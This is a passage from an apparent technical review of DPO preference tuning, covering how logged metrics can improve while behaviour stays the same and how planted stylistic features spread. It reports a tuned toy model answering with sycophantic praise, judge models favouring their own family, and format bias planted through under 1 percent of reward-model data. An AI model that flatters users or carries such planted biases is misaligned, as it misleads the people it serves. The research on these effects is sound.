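Once the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability, π_r, as to the same change in the chosen response's probability. As π_r approaches zero, the loss's slope with respect to π_r grows without limit, while its slope with respect to the chosen response's probability vanishes. Yan and colleagues call three consequences of this the "3D-properties": the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically,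 training degrades into only suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses that appear in no pair.

One example is a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the training pairs. The chosen responses become more likely at first. Later, both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely, while the two unseen responses become more likely.

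I'd put less weight on the slopes than on a simpler part of the explanation.

The asymmetry appears only when changes are measured in raw probability. In log-probability, the two slopes are equal and opposite, and in the paper's appendix, the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size. But chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt share many words and phrases, so lowering the probability of the rejected response tends to lower that of the chosen one too. The loss doesn't penalize this as long as the gap between them widens.

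In real models, a falling likelihood for the chosen responses is a poor indicator of how well a run went. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on pairs of mathematics responses from four combinations of sources. When the model family being trained had written both responses, the chosen response became less likely. For the 13-billion-parameter model, its average log-probability per token fell from −0.918 to −0.968. Over a 300-token solution, that is a total drop of 15, which makes the solution about 3 million times less likely. When either response came from elsewhere, the chosen response became more likely. Yet the run with the falling likelihood performed best, raising the share of answers with full marks from 32.2 to 37.1 percent, while the other three runs scored between 26.8 and 32.9 percent. The likelihood of its rejected responses also declined most slowly, and Yan and colleagues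 consider that decline more important than the change in the chosen responses' likelihood.

Separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses can show that the margin grew because the rejected response became less likely, but finding where the lost probability went requires sampling the model's own responses.

### Good numbers, unchanged behavior

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report a run in which nearly every logged number improved and the model behaved as before. They wanted a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. The model itself wrote the pairs, with a good refusal as chosen and its usual harmful compliance as rejected. After 153 steps of DPO with β = 0.1, the margin was 1.03 and the accuracy was about 100 percent. On 16 held-out harmful requests, the model refused none. Free generation didn't change even on prompts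 from the training set. (Sixteen prompts can't rule out a true refusal rate of up to about 19 percent, but that would still be a failure.)

In this run, the chosen responses became about 4,900 times more likely, based on their average reward of +0.85 at β = 0.1. The margin of 1.03 means the odds of refusal over compliance grew about 30,000-fold. A refusal that began a million times less likely than the harmful answer would still be about 34 times less likely after training.

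Menezes and colleagues give another reason why a larger margin may not change what the model generates. The margin compares two fixed texts, and each token's probability is calculated with the earlier tokens already in place. In free generation, the model has to choose the opening words itself. If training makes the rest of a refusal more likely but leaves its first word unlikely, the model will rarely produce the refusal.

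Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide a second case in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. One of their baselines, Inferred-Prefs-DPO, was meant to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. For each advice question, they sampled ten responses from the model, and a judge model labeled these and a human response by whether they endorsed the user. Each preference pair had a chosen response whose label matched the human response's and a rejected one whose label didn't. They used the same procedure for statements of intent to do harm, where the right label was always "critical".

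| | Advice questions | Harmful intentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, first to third epoch | 0.471 → 0.0004 | 0.261 → 0.0003 |
| Reward accuracy | 74.2% → 100% | 87.6% → 100% |
| Reward margin | 1.18 → 10.15 | 4.28 → 13.59 |
| Endorsement rate, before and after tuning | 82.6% → 89.4% | 52.3% → 8.4% |
| Target endorsement rate | about 51% | 0% |

By the third epoch (third pass through the data), the two runs look almost the same in the log, but one did most of what its developers wanted and the other didn't move toward its target at all. The apparent rise to 89.4 percent may be noise, since the confidence intervals overlap and the rate counts only the minority of responses that take an explicit stance. The model had still changed, because agreement between the old and new labels for each prompt was only modest (a Cohen's kappa of 0.359, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected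 by chance).

The difference between the two tasks fits the theory. A general shift toward criticism is correct on every harmful-intentions prompt, whereas the right answer to an advice question varies with the prompt, and the model could reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't test this explanation, and noisy labels could also explain the difference, since each human response came from a single non-expert. Following an unusual instruction resembles the advice task more than the harmful-intentions task.

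### What checkable benchmarks count

IFEval avoids the problem of fixed texts because the model writes its own responses, but the scoring rules still affect how visible a style is. The strict score is based on the response exactly as written. For the loose score, Zhou and colleagues check eight versions of the response and accept it if any one passes. They make these versions by deleting the asterisks used for bold or italics, the first line, and the last line, in every combination, including no deletions.

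If a tuned model is told to answer in lowercase letters and puts "What a lovely question!" on its own line before a proper lowercase answer, it fails the strict test but passes the loose one, which also checks the response without its first line. A strict score that falls while the loose score holds steady therefore suggests that the style is confined to the opening and closing lines. If both scores fall, the style has probably spread further. The loose score can also be too generous. Zhou and colleagues warn that a response over its word limit may pass once the first line is removed.

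The average can also hide opposite changes. A wordy, heavily formatted style helps with some of the 25 instruction types, such as writing a minimum number of words or highlighting a minimum number of sections, but hurts with others, such as staying under a word limit, choosing one of the listed options or adding nothing after a set closing phrase. A developer who suspects a style problem should check the scores by type.

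Small changes in the average may also be noise. With 541 prompts and a score near 75 percent, the standard error is almost 2 points. Smaller tests are much noisier. Menezes and colleagues' later safety training, which used imitation instead of DPO, lowered their model's score on a Portuguese IFEval from 27.8 to 22.2 percent. But all six models' scores on that test are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that it had 36 prompts and that the drop came from two of them.

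A high IFEval score may also reflect training on the kinds of instructions it tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to check for this. The benchmark adds 58 new kinds of constraint to 300 user prompts, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model tuned with DPO scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. Running both benchmarks helps to distinguish a loss of skill on familiar constraints from a loss of general instruction-following ability.

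Neither benchmark covers everything a user might ask for. *LIFT* (2026) classes IFBench's constraints as global, meaning they apply to the whole response, and notes that they don't test content. A model with a strong house style might follow a "no commas" instruction and still fail to keep one paragraph formal and the next one friendly.

### How a win rate can rise while compliance falls

Judge-scored tests come closer to measuring general appeal. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judge compares the model's answers with a baseline model's to produce a win rate.

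Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked judges on Arena-Hard to score answers overall and on five separate criteria. Across the models tested, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style (averaged over four judges), 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. These correlations are partly a halo effect, since the same judge gave all the scores. In a second experiment, whose results are harder to explain this way, the researchers altered the top-scoring model's answers and had a judge score them again.

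| Change to every answer | Drop in score |
| --- | --- |
| Make the wording bland and repetitive | 8% |
| Change one important fact to make it wrong | 13% |
| Compress as much as possible | 63% |
| Use a sarcastic tone | 96% |

Extreme compression may have made the text somewhat less clear, and the judges date from 2024. Still, they penalized brevity almost five times as much as a major error, which is a flaw in a test meant to detect models that write too much.

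Newer judges also have biases, which vary from judge to judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four open model families favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If the chosen responses came from a model related to the judge, training toward their style could therefore raise the win rate by itself. The same study found that the verdict reversed in 55.4 percent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for length in three of four judges, so changing the judge is an easy way to test whether a gain is real. Judges can also leave items unscored. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge had refused to score two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese MT-Bench, whatever the answer, and that eight of their earlier result files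 had the same gap.

Human raters have some of the same preferences. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B as released, one had additional DPO on preferences pooled from many people, one had preference tuning adapted to each participant, and one received a description of the participant in its prompt. After one response from each, participants chose the model with pooled tuning 28.5 percent of the time and the released model 22.0 percent. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57, and adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage.

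The tuned models' first responses were 71 characters longer on average, even though the original data collection had told models to stay under 50 words. The tuned models also scored about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for both sycophancy and acting like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. Participants also valued specificity, which was the strongest predictor of their ratings and which tuning also increased.

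GPT-4o, simulating the participants, had a similar preference for longer responses and ranked the models in nearly the same order. Agreement between a judge model and people therefore doesn't show that either is free of length bias.

A benchmark's overall win rate can hide a loss in instruction-following because few prompts conflict with the trained style. Suppose 5 percent of the prompts set a limit that the style breaks, and tuning lowers the win rate on these from 50 to 20 percent while raising it from 50 to 60 percent on the rest. The overall win rate is then 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20, or 58 percent, an apparent improvement of 8 points.

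Pyatkin and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions can also lower its preference scores. They trained the Tülu 3 DPO model further with a reward for satisfying checkable constraints. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One overtrained model answered a word problem about flower prices by repeating the required keywords in bold. The earlier DPO stage, however, had raised both scores, IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1 and AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 33.5. Developers need both kinds of test because neither score predicts the other.

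### A practical set of checks

**Before preference tuning, a simple classifier that sees only style can show how well style alone predicts the chosen response.** Its inputs are the differences within each pair in length, headings, bold type, list items, stock openings and similar marks. It is tested on held-out pairs, both overall and on the prompts that set explicit limits. If it is right 96 percent of the time, a DPO reward accuracy of 97 percent is almost no evidence that the model learned anything besides style. Reward accuracy on the pairs that the classifier gets wrong is more informative. Surface counts will miss a uniform tone, so a second classifier could read only the first and last sentences of each response.

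Prompts that forbid the trained style can test whether a tuned model still follows instructions. Each ordinary question gets two versions, one plain and one with a limit that a program can check, such as "answer in one word" or "use no headings". The original and tuned models generate their own answers to both, with the same settings that users will get. The plain version shows whether the model acquired the style, and the limited version shows whether it can suspend it. Some limits should agree with the style, to check that the model hasn't become worse at everything. A person should also read a sample of the answers that pass, to catch empty or useless ones.

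The original and tuned models should be compared prompt by prompt. For example, if 30 of 200 prompts pass only with the original model and 10 pass only with the tuned one, McNemar's test ignores the 160 prompts where the models agree. A fair coin would split the remaining 40 at least this unevenly about 2 times in 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this test on IFEval and found no significant change after tuning with their main method, which is some evidence that narrow preference tuning can leave instruction-following intact.

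It is useful to keep two held-out sets with the same prompts. One contains pairs in the target style, and the other contains original candidate pairs, including some in which the worse response has the style. Because the prompts are the same, a difference between the sets can't come from one having harder questions. Loss and accuracy are worth measuring on both sets at every saved checkpoint, and the prompts that forbid the style are worth running at a few of them.

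| Styled held-out loss | Original-pair loss | Compliance on forbidding prompts | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls | Steady or better | The model learned something beyond the style |
| Falls | Rises | Steady | The new style conflicts with the old labels, perhaps by design |
| Falls | Rises | Worse | The style is overriding instructions |
| Falls | Falls or steady | Worse | The original pairs contain too few conflicts to expose the problem |

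## Controlled experiments that vary one stylistic feature

In most preference datasets, style varies along with the source, subject and quality of the response. If a model tuned on such data gets worse at following instructions, any of these could be the cause. To isolate style, several research groups have controlled which responses have a stylistic feature and how often those responses are preferred. The feature usually appears in the tuned model's own answers, sometimes at a far higher level than in the training data. Few of these groups measured whether instruction-following suffered as a result.

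### Preferring three bold sections to two

Geng and colleagues ran the cleanest of these experiments alongside their work on labeling pairs by model size. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and added the request "Include bolded sections in your response." To generate the responses, they instead asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for an exact number of bolded sections, then checked the count with a pattern-matching program. They tuned the same model for one pass over 16,384 examples. In the main run, every chosen response had three bolded sections and every rejected response had two.

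The training prompts contained only the looser request, so both responses in a pair satisfied it. Because the model wrote each response separately, the wording also differed within pairs, but the number of sections was the only deliberate difference.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average sections written afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
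| DPO, reversed | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO, equal | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |

The two control runs rule out the obvious alternative explanations. When both the preferred and rejected responses had three sections, the count barely changed, so neither DPO itself nor exposure to three-section answers was responsible. Reversing the preference reduced the count to about one.

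Supervised fine-tuning on three-section responses lowered the count from 5.9 to 4.4, because the model was learning to imitate answers with fewer sections than it usually wrote. DPO with three-section responses as the chosen ones raised it to 81.1. (Imitation wasn't precise either. Fine-tuning on nine-section responses gave an average of 24.6, perhaps because a few runaway answers pulled it up.)

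One before-and-after example, a question about routes through a graph, illustrates the figure of 81 sections. The original model's answer had five sections, with ordinary headings such as "Problem Analysis", while the tuned model's answer was counted as having 89. The tuned model bolded phrases such as "100 edges" near the top, and further down it put asterisks around nearly every individual word, including "the" and "is". Both models answered zero. The count evidently includes any bold text, so the model had learned to use more bold rather than to divide its answer into more sections.

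The exact figure of 81.1 may be inflated, because Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and β by results on a validation set. If they selected for the highest count, they favored extreme outcomes. Still, tuning choices alone probably don't explain how a preference for three over two led to a count of 81.

### A direction without a target

The number three appears nowhere in the DPO loss. In the log-linear model from the theory section, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, which here is one extra section. Preferring three to two therefore gives the same push as preferring nine to eight. If tuning gives each section a weight w, then

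```
new probability of n sections  ∝  (old probability of n sections) · e^(w·n)
```

If the original counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5.9, the new counts are also Poisson, with a mean of 5.9 · e^w. A mean of 81.1 requires a weight w of about 2.6. With β = 0.1, that weight gives each training pair a margin of only 0.26 and a loss of 0.57, so the loss would keep falling if the model used even more bold. Geng and colleagues divided rewards by response length and used a β of 5 or 10, so their margins would differ. The same weight with a minus sign gives an average of 0.4 sections, so the reversed run looks milder partly because a count can't go below zero.

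Supervised fine-tuning does have a target, since its loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the training responses. To give DPO a target of three sections, a developer would need some pairs that prefer three sections to two and others that prefer three to four. The pushes toward more and fewer sections would then cancel, and the chosen responses would differ from the rejected ones by being closer to three. Geng and colleagues didn't try this. Styled datasets rarely contain both kinds of pair, because their rejected responses are plain and almost never too warm or too heavily formatted.

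An answer with 81 bold sections resembles neither response in any training pair. Yan and colleagues had predicted that probability would shift to such responses, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined during training. The bold-sections experiment shows that this probability can move to responses that exaggerate what distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

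This extrapolation is useful when the difference between the responses is quality. In a companion experiment, Geng and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. The 8B model's IFEval score rose from 78.2 to 80.0, even though no chosen response was better than what it could already write. The gain is about one standard error, but DPO on responses from two different models didn't damage instruction-following in this experiment.

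The bold-sections experiment did not test instruction-following. Its prompts asked for bold sections, so an answer with 81 of them technically complies. A request for exactly three sections, or for no bold text, would have shown whether the models could still limit or omit bold sections when asked.

### Planting a format in under 1 percent of the data

In the bold-sections experiment, every pair differed in the feature being tested. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller share of such pairs. They removed every response containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had one of these formats and the rejected one was the same text without it. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in format. An unbiased model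 would prefer the formatted version half the time.

| Share of planted pairs | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error of each score is about 3 points, so most of the single steps could be noise. The jumps for bold, from 66 to 88 percent, and for lists, from 51 to 71.5 percent, are too large to be noise. A share of 0.70 percent is at most about 500 pairs in a dataset of 71,600. These few pairs could have a large effect because the rest of the data contained no formatting and so did not train the model to ignore it.

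The researchers then used these reward models to label answers sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tuned that model with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. The more planted bold in a reward model's training data, the more bold the tuned model used. But the model tuned with the unplanted reward model also used more bold and lists than before tuning, so removing a format from a reward model's training data doesn't make its scores neutral toward that format.

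Repeated rounds of DPO amplified the formats further. In a separate comparison with a less format-heavy starting model, Zhang and colleagues split the prompts into three sets of 20,000, one for each round. After each round, they sampled new answers from the latest model and made that model the new reference. The first round alone produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on all 60,000 pairs, which fits the theory that more data of the same kind adds little. Later rounds produced much more bias. Resetting the reference model removes the penalty for earlier drift, so each new round moves an already more heavily formatted model further in the same direction.

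These results concern how often a format appears. They don't show whether the tuned models could leave it out on request.

### Planted correlations at 10 and 90 percent

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI tested constrained instructions such as "Write exactly 2 sentences", along with mathematics and questions about documents. They built nine training sets across these tasks and made two versions of each, planting a misleading pattern in 10 percent of the data in one and 90 percent in the other. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on every version, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which produced 162 models.

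Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. It uses the same implicit reward as DPO, but compares it with a reference point based on how far the model has drifted overall. Training pushes the rewards of desirable responses above that point and those of undesirable responses below it. The benefit of pushing a response further levels off, an idea taken from Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people perceive gains and losses.

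The table shows the percentage of correct responses on the three instruction tasks, averaged over the three model sizes, with 10 percent and 90 percent planted.

| Planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses limited to a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Special word ends every sentence; the tested skill is a word limit | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
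| Special word ends every sentence; the tested skill is avoiding a word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

Only the vocabulary task provides much evidence. Scores fell by 5.6 points under supervised fine-tuning and 3.0 under DPO, and all three model sizes got worse under both methods. Under KTO, scores rose by 1.5 points on average, but the 8B model's score fell by 3.2. The individual scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 prompts and a standard error of about 2 points for each score. The loss under supervised fine-tuning is therefore probably real, but DPO's loss is less certain and KTO's gain could easily be chance. The pattern planted in this task is also closer to a lack of variety than to a style.

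On the other two tasks, the scores are so close to zero that they could hardly fall. DPO's 11.9 percent comes almost entirely from the 3B model, which scored 34.0, while the 70B model scored 0.3. The planted feature may not have been spurious. In a training example that Shuieh and colleagues print, the prompt requires every sentence to end with the word "upon". Only the chosen response does this, so preferring it was correct.

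The other subjects suggest that a planted habit causes harm when it conflicts with the test. In one mathematics set, correct solutions always contained "the", "number" or "in". Raising the planted share to 90 percent left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher under all three methods, as expected, since a solution can contain "the" and still be right. In one set of document questions, every planted chosen response was "no answer", which conflicts directly with the test. Accuracy dropped from 46.5 to 10.8 percent under supervised fine-tuning, from 30.7 to 20.0 under KTO, and from 30.9 to 28.4 under DPO.

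The experiment leaves open whether DPO resists bad habits, because DPO may have changed the models very little. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO made one pass, and DPO's average on the document questions stayed between 28.4 and 31.1 percent in all eight conditions. The design also has no version with 0 percent planted, so even 10 percent could have caused most of the damage. That is a serious possibility given how little Zhang and colleagues needed.

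### Three tones on a very small model

Tone is closer to what developers tune for than word lists are. In a Stanford course project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) made authoritative, sycophantic and persuasive versions of UltraFeedback to tune a small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, to write new chosen responses meant to keep the content but change the tone, and left the original rejected responses unchanged.

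| Training | Validation loss | Win rate against the untuned model | Average benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 82% | 51.4 |
| Then DPO, original UltraFeedback | 0.60 | 82% | 49.4 |
| Then DPO, authoritative | 0.21 | 54% | 48.8 |
| Then DPO, persuasive | 0.15 | 40% | 51.2 |
| Then DPO, sycophantic | 0.10 | 26% | 49.0 |

Among the four DPO runs, models with lower validation loss had lower win rates. The sycophantic model had the lowest loss, meaning it best distinguished chosen from rejected responses by that measure, but its answers had the lowest win rate, 26 percent. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain, but 26 percent is clearly below half. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the sycophantic model lowest on helpfulness, relevance, factuality and harmlessness.

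The model's answers show why. When asked how to apply a function to every item in a Python list, it began, "Absolutely! That's a fantastic question! It's simply brilliant!" It named the correct tool, the `map()` function, but surrounded it with praise and told the user "You're absolutely right" when the user had only asked a question. The model retained the relevant knowledge, much as the bold-sections model still reached zero.

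The average benchmark scores in the table, which cover five tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, changed by less than 3 points. The project's headline "accuracy" figures measure the share of the other five models that each model beat, so a small drop in score can cause a large drop in rank. The authoritative model's figure fell from 0.78 to 0.30.

The reported preference accuracies are also puzzling if they are reward accuracies, which DPO software usually reports. The sycophantic run had 76 percent accuracy and a loss of 0.10. But if 24 percent of pairs had negative reward margins, the average loss would be at least 0.166, because each of those pairs has a loss of at least 0.693. The accuracies also differed between datasets at the start of training, when every reward margin is zero. They probably count the pairs in which the model gave the chosen response a higher raw probability.

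This experiment doesn't isolate tone. Gemma wrote only the chosen responses, so its other habits also predicted the label. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira also changed the training settings. Because the styled data quickly led to degenerate output, they limited those runs to 100 steps and lowered β from 0.1 to 0.0075. A lower β allows more drift for the same loss. If every pair had the same margin, a loss of 0.10 at this β would mean the log-odds of chosen over rejected had shifted by about 300, compared with 20 in the worked example at the start. Some of the exaggerated praise may come from the lower β. A fair comparison would include a neutral Gemma rewrite trained the same way.

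### Larger models and subtler styles

A half-billion-parameter model might exaggerate a tone because its abilities are limited. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, including cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data to show a trait. For 5 percent of the preference prompts, they made new pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. These changes were enough to induce every trait, though often at different rates on the two sets of test prompts. Because the traits were introduced at both stages of training, the results can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

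Model size alone may not protect much against this effect. In the vocabulary task at Scale AI, the 70B model lost the most under supervised fine-tuning, falling from 39.4 to 31.4 percent. Shuieh and colleagues thought larger models might be more robust overall, but called their evidence inconclusive. A larger model could plausibly learn to be warm in general and brief on request, but none of these planted datasets was designed to include such requests.

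Artificial features may also be unusually easy to learn. A pair of asterisks is a few tokens long and looks the same in every answer, whereas warmth depends on word choice throughout a response. The bold-sections pairs also had no consistent difference in quality for the model to learn alongside the style. When quality does vary, a model can learn both, as in the hotel experiment, where it relied on irrelevant details but still chose better than chance. The overshoot to 81 sections is therefore closer to a worst case than to what ordinary tuning would be expected to produce.

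An experiment to settle whether a spreading style causes models to break instructions would not be especially difficult. One model would write both responses in every pair, with equal quality and a planted tone in 0, 10, 50 or 90 percent of the chosen responses. The tuned models would then answer prompts that forbid the tone and the same prompts without the restriction. Until someone runs this experiment, evidence for the effect has to come from less controlled comparisons, in which the models generating the responses differ in many ways at once.

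## Comparing datasets: one pair of generators against many

Labeling pairs by model size means that a stronger model writes every chosen response and a weaker one writes every rejected response. This saves the cost of a judge, which Geng and colleagues put at about $10,000 for Tülu 3. Researchers disagree about whether the quality gap between two fixed models is enough to learn from when the models' habits also predict the label.

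### The delta learning hypothesis

The case for a single pair is based on the delta learning hypothesis, Geng and colleagues' proposal that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. In a first test, they removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Imitating the chosen responses lowered its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 78.2 to 81.1.

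They then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 78.6 |
| The same responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 | 79.5 |
| Tülu 3 data (many models, GPT-4o as judge) | 63.0 | 80.4 |

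The best single pair of generators matched the Tülu 3 data on average. Its chosen responses came from a model that scores 64.0 on IFEval, and the trained model scored almost 15 points higher. Model size was also a reasonable substitute for a judge, since GPT-4o's judgments matched the size-based label on 80.5 percent of response pairs.

On instruction-following, though, tuning on the single pair's data gave a score 1.8 points lower than tuning on the Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues got a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The single pair's data gave a slightly higher average (55.0 against 54.8) and a slightly lower IFEval score (71.5 against 72.3), but either difference could be noise.

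Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, the trained model's performance rose with the quality gap between the paired models up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then leveled off. Preferring the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. The researchers suspect that when both responses are far better than the trained model's own, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behavior.

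Training on a pair of models can also teach unwanted differences between them. The 3B Qwen model is easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5B one, and after training on that pair, the Tülu model's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. It also fell to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data, so the pair explains only part of the drop. The researchers also read through the response pairs and found some where the prompt allowed a brief answer, but the 3B model wrote out its reasoning while the 1.5B model gave just the answer. Such pairs reward elaboration even when a user might want one word.

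#### What the proof assumes

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's, and early training improves the student if

```
(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²)  >  α_0 · n
```

Each α measures how closely a model's weights line up with the ideal weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect). The subscripts c, r and 0 stand for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. The number n measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors.

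For a student that is right 80 percent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent, n has to stay below about 0.12, though it could in principle reach about 1. If the teachers' errors are random and there are many features, n is almost always close to zero, and the student improves.

House styles are systematic. If the student already overuses lists and the chosen teacher uses more lists than the rejected one, n is positive. The proof also guarantees an improvement only for a limited amount of training, which shrinks with the square of the distance between the teachers. Differences unrelated to quality add to that distance, so a pair with a large style gap should need gentler or shorter training.

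### Better reasoning, worse instruction-following

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes a much larger use of the method. The Think models write long reasoning before they answer. Few open models of that kind were available to form a pool, so the developers took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. For the Instruct models, which answer directly, they combined such pairs with judge-ranked pairs from many models and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

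| Model | Test | Before DPO | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 |
| Think 32B | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Instruct 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
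| Instruct 32B | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

DPO lowered all four Think scores and raised three of the four Instruct scores. Most of these changes are small, and the two kinds of model differ in more than the generators used for their data. For example, the Instruct data favored concise answers.

The drop was larger in a development run of the 7B Think model. DPO raised its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, with big gains in mathematics and code. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 79.7 to 75.2, even though the model that generated the chosen responses scored 87.4 on IFEval and the one that generated the rejected responses scored 62.3.

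Two things may explain why the model didn't learn such a clear lesson. First, only about 11 percent of the prompts came from sets built around explicit constraints, and even there many pairs probably tied on compliance. If the prompts were as hard as IFEval's and the two Qwen models failed independently, only the chosen response would comply in about 33 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one in 8 percent. The other 59 percent would be ties, and ties shifted weight toward style in the theory section's two-feature example. Second, most of the text in each training response is reasoning, but IFEval scores only the final answer. *Olmo 3* doesn't test either explanation.

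The next training stage, reinforcement learning, easily repaired the damage, though a developer who stops after DPO wouldn't get that benefit. The stage included rewards for satisfying checkable constraints. In a 1,000-step comparison, the model that had been through DPO reached 82.3 on IFEval, and the one that had skipped DPO reached 82.8.

### The same prompts with new responses

Curci and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of data. They started from a preference dataset built for a small OLMo 2 model, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. For the second version, they kept the prompts, replaced every response with one from a fixed pair of models, and labeled the larger model's response as chosen. They trained six models from several families on each version for 1,000 steps. The table shows the change in IFEval score, in percentage points.

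| Trained model | IFEval before | Original data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.2 | +9.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.9 | +12.1 | +4.3 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 40.5 | +13.7 | −3.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 52.9 | +5.6 | −1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.5 | +8.8 | +0.1 |

The original data raised IFEval scores by 8.8 points on average, while data from the single pair of generators left them unchanged. On the other six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics and code, the original data raised scores by an average of 1.1 points and the single-pair data lowered them by 0.4. The difference between the datasets was therefore mostly in instruction-following.

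To test whether these models were poorly suited to the prompts, Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was made, and tried five generator pairs from three families. The original data raised its IFEval score by 7.79 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.31 on average, with results from −1.32 to +1.08. They also ran all five pairs on four of the six earlier models, and the original data did better on IFEval in every run.

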